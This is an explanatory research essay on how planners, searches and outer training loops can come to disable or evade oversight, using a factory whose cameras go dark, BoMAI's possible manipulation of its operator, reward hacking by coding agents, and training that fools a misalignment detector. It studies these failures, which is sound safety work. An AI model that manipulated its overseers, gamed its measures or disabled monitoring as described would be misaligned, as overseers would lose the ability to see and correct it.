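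One commenter described a model whose false predictions are never exposed. It correctly predicts the reward for any action the human mentor might take. Its predictions for other actions can be anything, as long as the one for the highest-ranked action is correct. Suppose the mentor's best action earns 0.6, and three unusual actions would earn 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If the model predicts 0.7 for the first and 0 for the other two, BoMAI takes the first and receives 0.7, so it sees no evidence against the model. The model can thus steer BoMAI toward any action that is at least as good as the mentor's best.

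Cohen replied that the assumption excludes a model that favors certain actions because of their effects outside the room, since its predicted rewards depend on outside events, and that a model that favors them for any other reason is benign. The commenter accepted that the harmful versions were the kind the assumption was meant to exclude. But the example shows how much of a planner's behavior can depend on predictions about plans that nobody has tried.

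A second objection was that simulating the outside world might be useful. To predict what reward the operator will give, a model has to predict the operator's thoughts, which may be about what will happen after the episode. Cohen answered that the assumption only required some of the simulation to be wasted. He had tried to derive this from the more basic principle that the fastest way to simulate one course of events never includes simulating an incompatible one, but hadn't found a way to formalize it. The commenter doubted that the principle was true in general. A similar doubt applies to memory, since a model that already has to store the operator's expectations about the outside world may need little extra space to represent the outside world itself.

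Another commenter questioned whether a result about the limit needed any such machinery. If a bad model led BoMAI to tamper with its memory and the outcome differed from the prediction, the model would lose probability, so this could happen only finitely many times. Cohen objected that BoMAI would then learn by doing the dangerous thing. He wanted its predictions about tampering to become correct without it having to try.

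### Oversight inside the room

BoMAI's benignity concerns only the world outside the room, and its operator is inside. The operator is also its overseer, who judges its answers and can end the episode. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, and correct ones only so far as the operator can recognize them. In the forum thread, a commenter argued that a sufficiently capable BoMAI would manipulate the operator's mind to get the maximum reward. Cohen agreed that the design gives no guarantee about what happens to the operator.

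The commenter worried that BoMAI might persuade the operator of a harmful idea that would then spread to the outside world, even though BoMAI gained nothing from its spreading. Cohen disagreed, and his reply is close to the argument that unmodeled effects are accidental: "with optimization pressure, surprising things happen, but without optimization pressure, surprising things don't." He offered this only as a default until someone examines the particular case more closely.

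An idea persuasive enough to win over the operator may also be more likely to persuade other people, just as the power that speeds up the machines in the factory example also trips the cameras. That correlation would lead BoMAI's search to favor ideas that spread. The exchange offers no data on how often this would cause serious harm.

### Adding the cameras to the model

Adding the omitted cameras to the model doesn't change the choice between the right press's fast plan and the slow one if the objective is still output alone. Suppose engineers record whether the cameras worked in each run and refit the model with a camera variable. The model now predicts that the fast plan darkens the screens 80% of the time, and that its runs average 100 units when the screens are dark and 60 when they aren't. The plan's overall score is still 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92.

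A variable for the cameras lets the planner evaluate plans that nobody has tried. Suppose a short burst of power before the run would certainly trip the cameras but reduce output by 3 units, and no past run included such a burst. Without the variable, a model that subtracts those 3 units from the usual average predicts 89 units, and the planner rejects the burst. With the variable, the model can combine the facts that bursts trip the cameras and that fast runs always finish when the screens are dark. It predicts 97 units and the planner chooses the burst, so the camera failure, which had been selected by contribution, is now intended.

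The same variable also lets engineers require every plan to have at least a 95% chance of leaving the cameras on, which excludes both the burst and the fast plan on the right press. They could instead subtract a penalty for each outage. With a penalty of p units, the fast plan scores 92 − 0.8p, so it beats the slow plan unless p is more than 27.5. Engineers can't choose the penalty safely without knowing how much output the blackouts add.

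A path-specific objective, which scores each plan as if the cameras stayed on, doesn't need a penalty. The fast plan then scores 60 and the burst 57, so the planner chooses the slow plan, which scores 70, and a blackout doesn't raise any plan's score. But outages can still occur as side effects. If an uninterrupted fast run made 130 units, the fast plan would score 78 with the cameras on. The planner would choose it, and the screens would go dark in 80% of runs. To prevent those outages too, the engineers would need either the 95% requirement or a separate circuit for the cameras.

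All of these remedies depend on what the new variable represents. If it records only whether the cameras have power, the fast plan on the left press passes the 95% requirement, because that press shakes a cable loose, which cuts the view but leaves the power on. The plan's recorded average of 90 units is the highest among the plans that remain, so the planner chooses it. The engineers have protected the power supply, but that average still includes the benefit of the loose cable, for which the model has no variable. A better variable would record whether supervisors could see the run.

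Engineers can get some of the benefit without giving the planner a camera variable. One commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* asked whether BoMAI needed a working box or only needed to believe it was in one. The equivalent in the factory is to fit the model only to runs that supervisors could see. Of 1,000 fast runs on the right press, this leaves about 200, which average 60 units. The planner then chooses the slow plan over the fast one on the right press, and it still can't plan a blackout.

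This assumes that the watched runs are otherwise like the unwatched ones. If the cameras mostly keep working when the machines are lightly loaded, and supervisors rarely stop such runs, the average from watched runs will be too high. The left press is a harder problem because it shakes the cable loose every time, so no supervisor has ever seen one of its fast runs. The filtered records contain nothing about that plan, so the engineers have to exclude it or test it with the cable secured.

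## Whether planners seek out errors in their models

The factory's fitted model was right about the average output of the plans in its records. Most world models also make mistakes, and a search for the highest-scoring plan tends to favor plans whose scores are too high. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for this effect. According to *Goodhart's Curse*, neutrally optimizing a proxy for some true measure "seeks out upward divergence" of the proxy from that measure. For a planner, the proxy is the modeled score and the true measure is the real result. If a long search ends on plans that the model gets badly wrong, those plans might also affect the cameras in unexpected ways.

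### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains why the option with the highest estimate tends to disappoint, even when every estimate is unbiased. Suppose a planner compares 100 schedules that would each make 480 units, and the model's forecast for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 units. Because the schedules are equally good, choosing the highest forecast means choosing the largest positive error. The largest of 100 normal draws averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, by a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024). The chosen schedule's forecast therefore averages about 505 units, but the factory makes 480.

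The proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) uses only two comparisons. The chosen plan's forecast is at least as high as the truly best plan's forecast, and its real result is no higher than the truly best plan's result. The chosen plan is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the truly best plan. The truly best plan's overestimate averages zero because the errors don't affect which plan is truly best.

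In this example the curse only causes disappointment, since every schedule makes 480 units. The curse shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with equally spaced true values, and later corrected their figures in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). When the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the chosen option's average overestimate is 0.85 if the options are equally good, 0.54 if their true values are spaced 1 apart, and 0.07 if they are spaced 3 apart. The chance of picking the best option rises from 33% to 73% and then 98%.

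An error in the model can move a plan up the ranking only if it affects some plans' forecasts more than others. If the model overstates the speed of a press that every schedule uses equally, all the forecasts are too high by the same amount and their order stays the same.

Under the four cases, such an error is selected by contribution, because it raises the modeled score. The planner doesn't intend the error, since it has no variable for its own mistakes. The phrase "seeks out" is therefore misleading about what the planner computes, though it fairly describes where the search ends up.

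### Why search drifts toward unfamiliar plans

A fitted model usually makes larger errors on plans unlike those in its records. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 equally good schedules, of which 990 resemble past schedules and 10 don't, and picks the one with the highest forecast. The forecast errors have a standard deviation of 10 units for the familiar schedules and 30 for the unfamiliar ones. On average, the highest forecast among the familiar schedules is about 32 units too high, and the highest among the unfamiliar ones is about 46 units too high. The planner picks an unfamiliar schedule about 78% of the time, although only 1% of the candidates are unfamiliar. The model underestimates unfamiliar schedules as often as it overestimates them, but the planner doesn't choose the underestimated ones.

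In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to choose actions. *RENEW* (2026) defines the field's term "model exploitation" as a policy finding transitions that the learned model misestimates and using them to get high returns that don't carry over to the real environment. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes how the training system World-VLA-Loop responds to this problem. It keeps adding the updated policy's behavior to the model's data, because a fixed simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits.

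*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some exploitable error is nearly unavoidable. It calls a model exploitable if one policy does better than another under the model but worse in reality. If a set of policies contains some policy and all slight variations of it, any model whose ranking of the set differs at all from the true ranking gets at least one pair backwards (leaving aside cases where all the policies tie).

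Such a reversal can be worse when the planner looks further ahead. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the model's one-step predictions are off by at most 1% in total variation distance. With an effective horizon of 10 steps, a reversed pair can differ by at most about 0.83 in both rankings, out of a possible return of 10. With a horizon of 100 steps, the limit is about 50 out of 100. These are worst cases, and the theorem doesn't establish how often a search ends on a reversed pair.

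### Planning longer and doing worse

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this by executing a planner's current plan after every round of its search. Their main task has 148 problems in which an agent must go from one room to another through a door. The world model, DINO-WM, predicts the features of future camera images. In each round, the planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes are closest to a goal image, and samples the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30.

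The plan solved 56% of the problems after 11 rounds, but only 39% after the usual 30 and 28% after 60. Meanwhile, its predicted distance from the goal kept falling. The final plan failed on 64 (52%) of the 122 problems that the planner had solved at some point in its 30 rounds.

Tian and colleagues traced these failures to a mistake in the training data. The stored positions showed the agent moving half as far as it did in the images, so the model underestimated the effect of each action, and the search exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. After they fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the final plan lost 5% of solved problems, down from 52%. Fine-tuning on the original positions brought almost no improvement, which is good evidence that the planner was exploiting this error.

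The effect varies a lot between planners. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and search method. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%, and in two of those six it failed on none.

*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version in a simulated maze. Its planner adjusts its actions step by step in whichever direction most reduces the predicted distance from a subgoal. The researchers executed its plans from 720 saved states after different amounts of search. The real error fell from 25.3 with no search to 23.0 after 10 steps, then stayed about level, at 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The gap between real and predicted error grew from 8.6 to 16.7, so most of the later search lowered only the predicted error.

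*The reverse Goodhart problem* points out that maximizing a proxy almost certainly raises the true goal less than maximizing the true goal directly would, which is a tautology. But maximizing the proxy need not eventually make the true goal worse. It did in the two-room task, while in the maze the real result mostly stopped improving.

Some planners show little sign of exploiting errors in their models. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small gaps between predicted and actual returns on a two-link pendulum swing-up task, and suggests that a short horizon and frequent replanning explain this. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), all the planners were too optimistic by nearly the same amount, between 2.05 and 2.19 at the shortest horizon. There was no evidence that combining gradient-based search with sampling exploited the model more than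 sampling alone. Some of that optimism came from a value estimate that its designers had deliberately biased upward, so a high forecast alone doesn't show that a search found an error in the model.

### What the remedies reveal

If search favors errors that differ between plans, a planner should do better when it discounts the plans its model is least sure about. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian way to do this, averaging each estimate with a prior expectation and giving noisier estimates less weight. Suppose the factory's engineers expect real output to vary between schedules with a standard deviation of 10 units. The best familiar schedule's apparent advantage then shrinks by half, from 32 units to 16. The best unfamiliar schedule's advantage shrinks from 46 units to under 5, so the familiar schedule now ranks higher.

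Engineers rarely know how large a model's errors are, so they use proxies such as disagreement within an ensemble, a group of separately trained models. A planner can penalize plans on which the models disagree. In the two-room task, a penalty of this kind raised the final plan's success from 39% to 61%. Pessimistic methods go further and treat a poorly known transition as if it led to a dead end.

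Other methods keep the search close to recorded behavior. Liu and colleagues trained a generator on past trajectories and used the world model to pick the best of 100 proposals, with no further search. The real error was 20.2, lower than after any amount of search by the original planner. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) went further and tested choosing actions without the model. On 168 simulated robot tasks where the model's errors were large, averaging the 30 most relevant recorded action sequences solved 127, while using the model to choose among recorded sequences solved at most 87.

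Limiting each action to its usual range does not necessarily keep a plan near the data. When Tian and colleagues imposed this limit, the two-room planner still lost 37% of the problems it had solved. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, the planner lost 16% with or without the limit, because it combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. A factory schedule could likewise be unfamiliar even if each machine runs at a familiar speed.

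Another remedy is to train the model on the kinds of states and actions that the planner's search reaches. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) trains the model on states and actions altered slightly in the ways that most increase its prediction error, including ones outside the recorded trajectories. This makes the predicted score change more smoothly as the planner adjusts its actions.

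None of these methods requires a variable for oversight, and none would directly detect a threat to it. Five factory models that all omit the cameras can make identical predictions about the output of a schedule that shuts the cameras off. The penalties protect the cameras only if familiar schedules are safer for them, and they aren't always. The fast plan on the right press is very familiar, but it darkens the screens in 80% of its runs.

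### Overestimation has no direction

Model exploitation favors plans whose real results fall short of their forecasts. This differs from favoring plans that escape oversight, and in the factory the two can conflict. The hand-written model leaves out stops. Its forecast for a schedule with a risky run is therefore correct if the screens are dark but too high if supervisors halt the run, so a day that falls short of its forecast is a sign that the cameras worked.

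Errors that have nothing to do with supervisors can help or harm oversight. A data sheet might list a worn press at 60 parts an hour when it makes 40. The planner will give that press too much work, and if the press also draws less power than the alternatives, the cameras will trip less often. Or the model might omit the jams that happen in overdrive. The planner will then use overdrive too often, and the cameras will trip more often. In both cases, the planner chooses the schedule because an error makes it look better than it is.

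So exploitation gives us a reason to expect unfamiliar schedules, which may have large effects that the model doesn't predict. To conclude that these effects tend to harm monitoring, we also need a premise about how unfamiliar conditions affect monitoring.

### The argument from unfamiliar situations

The best candidate for that premise comes from how people build oversight. Engineers choose the circuit for the cameras, the thresholds for the alarms and the training for the supervisors with ordinary schedules in mind, and they repair whatever fails under those schedules. If the cameras work on 99% of familiar schedules, an unfamiliar schedule can raise that figure by at most one percentage point but can lower it by up to 99. A change with no aim is then more likely to do harm than good, just as a random change to a working machine is more likely to break it than to improve it.

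The earlier example of 1,000 schedules shows how much this could matter. The planner outputs an unfamiliar schedule 78% of the time. Suppose that 1% of familiar schedules disable the cameras, and that among unfamiliar schedules, camera failure is unrelated to the model's error.

| Failure rate on unfamiliar schedules | Failure rate on all 1,000 candidates | Failure rate on chosen schedules |
|---|---|---|
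| 0% | 0.99% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 20% | 1.19% | 16% |

In the last row, camera failure is about 13 times as common among the plans the search selects as among the candidates. The search selects failures by correlation, since a failure contributes nothing to the forecast. This doesn't require shared wiring that links output to power draw, or a fitted model that reflects the benefit of past blackouts. In the first row, the search makes failures rarer, so the argument depends on what is in the first column.

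Good safety engineering can make that number small. A relay might cut power to the machines whenever the load on the circuit is abnormal, and supervisors might halt any schedule they don't recognize. A plan that exploits an error in the model also tends to do badly at its task, which draws attention to it, although the damage may come before anyone notices. Overseers may also be familiar with plans that the model's data doesn't cover, for example when the model is based on one year of records from a factory whose supervisors have worked there for twenty.

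Experiments on model exploitation offer some indirect evidence for the reply. Liu and colleagues took eight candidate plans from each of several sources at 300 maze states and checked how well the world model's ranking matched the real outcomes. The rank correlation was 0.41 for recorded actions but −0.03 for plans produced by search, so the model's ranking was no longer useful for optimized plans. Part of the drop may come from comparing eight search results that all had good forecasts, but this can't explain why the model's average optimism was 17.4 for those plans and only 1.9 for recorded actions.

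Tian and colleagues tried to detect failing plans with novelty scores, which measure how far a plan's predicted states lie from the training data. Scores based on the predictions reached at most 0.63 on an accuracy measure where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect, because a failing plan's predicted future looked as ordinary as a successful one's. If the factory's supervisors approved schedules by reading the planner's forecasts, a long search could likewise find a bad schedule that they would approve because its forecast looked ordinary.

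But in both experiments the search was optimizing the predictions that the judge relied on. It does not optimize the footage from cameras on the factory floor in this way. Jia and colleagues found that this difference can be large. On one set of robot tasks, they tested how well a measure of distance from the goal separated successes from failures. It scored 0.94 on the same scale when applied to the real outcome, but only 0.54 when applied to the model's prediction of that outcome. The planner's plans had made the predictions useless for monitoring.

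None of these experiments included a monitor that the plans could physically disable. A better test of the reply would measure how often such monitors fail as plans get further from the model's training data, comparing plans that use similar amounts of power and other shared resources. To support the reply, the failure rate would have to rise with that distance across many monitors designed by different people, since the result for one factory's cameras might only reflect its wiring. The rate would also have to rise for monitors with ordinary safeguards such as backup power. Otherwise, the experiment would show only that fragile equipment breaks under unusual conditions.

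## Selection by real results: training, replanning and the choice of planner

The arguments so far concern how a planner chooses within a single search. The third argument for systematic selection is that factories run many searches, and people compare the results and keep the best. This can make planners that disable oversight more common, even if no search takes oversight into account. For example, the factory's managers kept the setting that darkened the screens because it made more units.

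Outer selection is a choice among planners, models or settings according to their real results. It is selection by contribution when it favors camera failures because they raise output. This can happen only if losing oversight improves the results that people or programs compare, the candidates differ in how they affect oversight, and whatever the process keeps continues to have the same effect.

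### Replanning after a bad day

The simplest outer loop needs only one planner and one rule. Suppose many schedules tie for the top predicted output of 500 units, and 10% of them trip the camera supply. The planner repeats yesterday's schedule if it actually made 500 units, and otherwise picks one of the tied schedules at random.

Supervisors who can see the floor halt a run on 40% of days, so a schedule that leaves the cameras on lasts 2.5 days on average. When the screens are dark, only breakdowns reduce output. If these happen on 2% of days, a schedule that trips the cameras lasts 50 days on average. The long-run share of days with dark screens is then

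0.1 × 50 / (0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 2.5) = 0.69.

The screens are dark on 69% of days, although only 10% of the tied schedules darken them. The world model never changes and the planner breaks each tie at random, so the selection comes entirely from the rule about when to replan.

AI agents that write code also revise their plans after seeing results. *SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier experiment on reward hacking, or raising a measured score without improving what it is supposed to measure. The agents repeatedly rewrote programs using feedback from running them. On KernelBench, which tests speeding up code for graphics processors, 73.8% of optimizations improved an easily computed measure but not performance on the real task. The figure was 46.8% on ALE-Bench, which tests the optimization of algorithms. Having the agents criticize their own changes lowered the KernelBench rate by 17 to 19 percentage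 points in some cases but had no consistent benefit on ALE-Bench.

These rates show that feedback loops often improve the measured result in unwanted ways. They are weaker evidence about planners that represent nothing beyond their task, because a language model may understand the measure and exploit it deliberately.

### Hidden incentives in population-based training

Automated training can run many candidates through an outer loop at once. Population-based training, for example, trains models in parallel and ranks them at regular intervals. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly changes the copies' settings, such as the learning rate. According to *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), this gives more computation to models that do well early and makes them the starting points for further search.

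Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether this outer loop can find strategies that the learners inside it would otherwise ignore. Such a shift occurs when a learning system's own behavior changes the data it later receives. For example, a recommender can become more accurate by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict, rather than by predicting clicks better.

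In their terminology, an incentive is present if a behavior would improve performance. It is hidden from a learner that wouldn't learn the behavior more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. Otherwise, it is revealed. Changing the training procedure can reveal an incentive even if the performance measure stays the same.

Krueger and colleagues built two small tests. In one, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers that each average zero. Its loss is the squared error, so its best guess is zero for both. But if its guess for one number is above 0.5, the other number becomes zero on the next step. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current loss and makes the next step's guess easier.

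The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous action. Compared with defecting, cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1. Constant cooperation averages 0 per step, and constant defection averages −1/2. The training rule counts only the current reward, which favors defection. If the learner cooperates anyway, training has revealed the incentive to improve its future conditions.

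Without the outer loop, learners in both tests almost never sacrificed current performance for a later benefit, but with population-based training they often did. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and found that larger populations and shorter intervals between rankings made these failures more common.

The failures appeared even when the procedure ranked learners after every step, using only that step's reward. This is likely because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it already receives the benefit. Krueger and colleagues give an example that starts with five cooperating learners, each earning 0. One switches to defection, earns 1/2, and replaces a cooperator with a copy of itself. On the next step, the copy earns 1/2 because the learner it replaced had cooperated, but the original defector earns −1/2. If we continue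 the example with the same rule and no further training, both defectors then earn −1/2, and copies of the cooperators replace them within a few steps.

Two further experiments separated the possible causes. When Krueger and colleagues used REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes rewarded choices more likely, as the outer loop, learners cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. This supports the explanation that the outer loop optimizes for rewards further ahead than the learners do. The other experiment used Q-learning with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards, yet 10 of 30 runs ended in mostly cooperative behavior. Its estimates attributed the benefits of earlier cooperation to current cooperation, much as the fitted factory model attributes past blackouts to the fast plan. However, the learner always defected unless the experimenters supplied both a particular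 starting state and an artificial memory of a bad defection.

### A remedy that worked only in the simple tests

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment on every step. If a learner makes the next step easier, another learner benefits, so the first gains no advantage in the ranking. In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of 10 ranked after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

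They then tried population-based training on the simulated news recommender that Farquhar and colleagues later used, ranking the networks by accuracy in 20 trials. Accuracy rose faster than without population-based training, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster.

The outer loop changed users more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Comparing networks of equal accuracy controls for the drift that accuracy causes by itself. But the comparison averages over all time steps, and networks that become accurate sooner spend longer changing their users afterward, so it doesn't fully separate the effect of an added incentive from the effect of becoming accurate early.

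Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes in users under population-based training. Krueger and colleagues consider the method unsuitable here because the copies of the environment drift apart, so the best recommendations in one may be wrong in another. Swapping planners between factories could fail for a similar reason if each factory needs different schedules.

These environments contain the unwanted opportunities by design. The experiments therefore show that an outer loop can exploit an opportunity that the training rule inside it ignores, but they don't measure how often such opportunities occur in real tasks.

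### A tuned planner that broke its simulator

*On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Rajan and colleagues, 2021) applied outer selection to a planner called PETS, which learns a model of a simulated robot's movements and searches for the action sequence with the highest predicted reward. Zhang and colleagues automatically tuned the settings of PETS's model training or its search, using the average reward from the three most recent trials in the simulator. They chose this measure because a learned model's accuracy can correlate only weakly with the reward its planner earns.

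*The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a task that rewarded a simulated robot called Half Cheetah for its forward speed. With the tuned planner, the robot turned stumbles into cartwheels and chained them together instead of running. It went so fast that the simulator, MuJoCo, began to produce numerical errors.

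The cartwheels were selected by contribution, because they raised the reward compared during tuning. Neither account suggests that the numerical errors also raised it. The errors seem to have come from extreme speed, so they are closer to selection by correlation, like a camera's power supply tripping when the machines run fast. Ranking planners by real results can therefore favor an effect that doesn't improve those results.

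### Circuits scored on a physical chip

The clearest demonstration of selection for an unrepresented property comes from electronics. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to design a circuit that distinguishes a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone.

The circuit occupied a 10 × 10 block of cells in the corner of a reconfigurable chip. A string of 1,800 bits specified each cell's logical function and its connections to its neighbors. The circuit had no clock, and a signal crossed each cell in a few nanoseconds, so the cells had to distinguish input periods about 100,000 times longer than their delays.

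Thompson started with 50 random strings. His program loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second tones and measured how much the average output voltage differed between the two frequencies. It carried the best string into the next generation unchanged and produced the other 49 by recombining and mutating strings, with higher-ranked ones more likely to be parents. After about 4,100 generations, the circuit's output appeared perfect on an oscilloscope. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

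Thompson held cells at constant values to find out which ones affected performance. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of these had no path of wires or logic to the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit perform worse, and in one case the circuit failed badly. Thompson suggests that these cells influenced their neighbors through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

The string of bits contains no variable for either mechanism. A simulator that models only the specified functions and connections would give the same score to two circuits that differ only in a cell with no path to the output. Scoring circuits in that simulator therefore can't select for coupling, although a finished circuit might show some by accident. This contrast is an inference from how the simulator would compute its scores, because Thompson didn't run the comparison.

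The final circuit also depended on temperature and on its position on the chip. It worked throughout the 10 °C range it had encountered during evolution, but its output became unsteady at 43.0 °C and 23.5 °C. When Thompson moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

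Thompson planned to make later circuits more robust by scoring each on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages. A similar test for planners would use several factories with different wiring. That would reduce planners' reliance on one factory's shared circuit, but not on anything the factories have in common. If supervisors halt risky runs in every factory, a planner that darkens the screens by several methods would still have an advantage.

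### Deployment as an outer loop

Developers run an outer loop whenever they compare planners and deploy one. They may also create such a loop unintentionally. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) studies language models that were trained on the good outputs users kept from earlier models. For example, GPT-3.5's training data included web text that users had produced with GPT-3 and chosen to share.

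The paper proves that this process is equivalent to a special case of REINFORCE in which an output earns a reward of 1 or 0. Users' choices act as a reward function that developers never wrote down and may find hard to control. The paper warns that this reward function could conflict with safety training.

In the factory, engineers might archive every schedule that met its target and train the next planner to reproduce the archive. Suppose 10% of the original schedules darken the screens and, as before, schedules meet their target on 98% of days when the screens are dark and 60% of days when they aren't. If each planner reproduces its archive accurately, each round multiplies the ratio of schedules that darken the screens to those that don't by 0.98/0.6, or about 1.63. Their share rises to 15% after one round, 56% after five and 94% after ten, even if no engineer prefers dark screens.

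### How strong is outer selection?

Outer loops usually compare far fewer candidates than a planner's search does. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 20 planners scores about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million schedules about 4.9. As in the earlier statistical model, the average shift in an effect is this distance multiplied by the correlation r.

| Candidates compared | Best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Shift in the effect if r = 0.3 | Shift in the effect if r = 0.7 |
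|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.56 | 1.31 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 2.70 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.46 | 3.40 |

At the same correlation, choosing among a million candidates shifts the effect about 2.6 times as far as choosing among 20. But an outer loop can have the higher correlation, because camera failures may directly raise real output. Choosing the best of 20 planners at r = 0.7 shifts the effect more than choosing the best of 10,000 schedules at r = 0.3. If the modeled score is unrelated to camera failures, choosing among a million schedules by that score doesn't select for failures, but choosing among 20 planners by real output still can.

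The size of the advantage relative to other variation matters too. In the managers' comparison of two settings, dark screens added 20 units to average output. If other factors make the measured averages vary with a standard deviation of 20 units, the managers have a 76% chance of keeping the setting that darkens the screens. If that standard deviation is 100 units, the chance is 56%. With ten settings of each kind, the chances of keeping one that darkens the screens rise to about 89% and 60%.

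Rare effects are harder to select from a small group. If only 0.13% of planner versions disable the cameras, a group of 20 contains such a version less than 3% of the time. Thompson's program scored about 250,000 circuits, counting repeated tests of the same one, and it kept producing new variants by mutation. A factory that tries two settings for a month each has much less opportunity to find an unusual way around its supervisors. Small advantages matter more when each round starts from the previous round's winners, as in the archive example.

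### The judge determines the direction

Managers who see only the number of finished units will tend to keep planners that prevent halts, while engineers who notice dark screens will reject those planners. Outer selection can therefore protect oversight if the people choosing the planner can tell when oversight has failed.

Judging planners by their safety record isn't enough if the record comes from the cameras. Suppose one planner causes five unsafe runs a month but darkens the screens during four of them, so supervisors record only one. A second planner causes three without darkening the screens, and supervisors record all three. The first planner is more dangerous but has the better record. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses the general problem that sensor readings can look good either because nothing is wrong or because someone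 has tampered with the sensors to make it look that way.

Developers can add a direct check on the cameras, but its value depends on how they use it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* considers developers whose training ideas produce an AI with the intended goals 10% of the time. Their test passes 90% of the AIs with those goals and 10% of the others. If they discard every AI that fails and try another idea, an AI that passes has a 50% chance of having the intended goals. If they instead train the AI to pass, the post argues that the chance probably stays near 10%, because training can find a small change that fools the test.

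The post acknowledges that real developers fall between these cases, since they use earlier test scores to decide what to try next. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, adds that ordinary training objectives already contain many partial measures of alignment, so training and testing are less cleanly separated than in the example.

The same distinction applies to camera failures that are hard to see. Suppose 10% of planner versions darken the screens and 2% freeze them on an old image. Engineers reject 95% of the versions that darken the screens, 5% of those that freeze them, and none of the others. The share of versions that disable the cameras falls from 12% to 2.7%, but 79% of the remaining failures are frozen images. If the engineers fed their verdicts into an automatic tuner that also rewarded output, the tuner could turn versions that darken the screens into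 versions that freeze them.

Updates can also damage oversight without being selected for that effect. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety and security in AI agents, warns that changes to an agent's prompts, memory, tools or policies can remove safety behaviors while leaving its competence intact. Developers who compare versions only by competence would have no reason to reject such a change.

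Selection on results can also improve unmeasured behavior. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a process that rewrites the software around an AI agent and selects the rewritten agents by a numerical grade. To limit the risk of inflated scores, its designers selected agents on a different signal from the one the agents optimized. They then tested the selected agents on KernelBench tasks that were not used in selection. Across 38 combinations of task and training context, reward hacking became less common in successive selected agents, though the grade had never measured it. The researchers could not identify which rewrites caused the decline.

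## How to test whether an effect was selected

If cameras fail more often under the schedules a planner chooses than under others, the reason could be correlation, contribution or intention. To narrow this down, engineers can compare chosen schedules with random ones, lengthen the search, refit the model to records from runs in which the cameras couldn't fail, and move the cameras to see whether the planner's choices follow them.

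| Test | Accident | Correlation | Contribution | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare chosen plans with random feasible plans | Same failure rate | Higher rate | Higher rate | Higher rate |
| Lengthen the search | Rate stays flat | Rate usually rises | Rate usually rises, if the search's own scores include the benefit | Rate rises once the search finds a way to cause the effect |
| Keep the cameras on and refit the model | Same choice | Same choice | Choice changes, if the benefit decided it | Choice changes, if the benefit decided it |
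| Move or repair the cameras | Plans don't follow | Plans don't follow | Plans follow only after new results come in | Plans follow once the model registers the change |

### Random plans and longer searches

The result of comparing chosen plans with random ones depends on which random plans the engineers use. If the random plans include schedules that leave most machines idle, almost any useful schedule will draw more power than average, and the planner will look dangerous even if a human scheduler would trip the cameras just as often. A fairer comparison uses only random schedules that finish the day's jobs.

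The engineers also need enough searches. In the earlier statistical model, a random schedule trips the cameras 0.13% of the time, and the best of 10,000 schedules trips them 2.7% of the time if score and strain have a correlation of 0.3. Over 200 independent searches, two or more failures would occur about 3% of the time if the effect were accidental, and about 97% of the time with that correlation. The engineers can run the schedules on a test circuit with the same loads to avoid cutting off the real supervisors' cameras.

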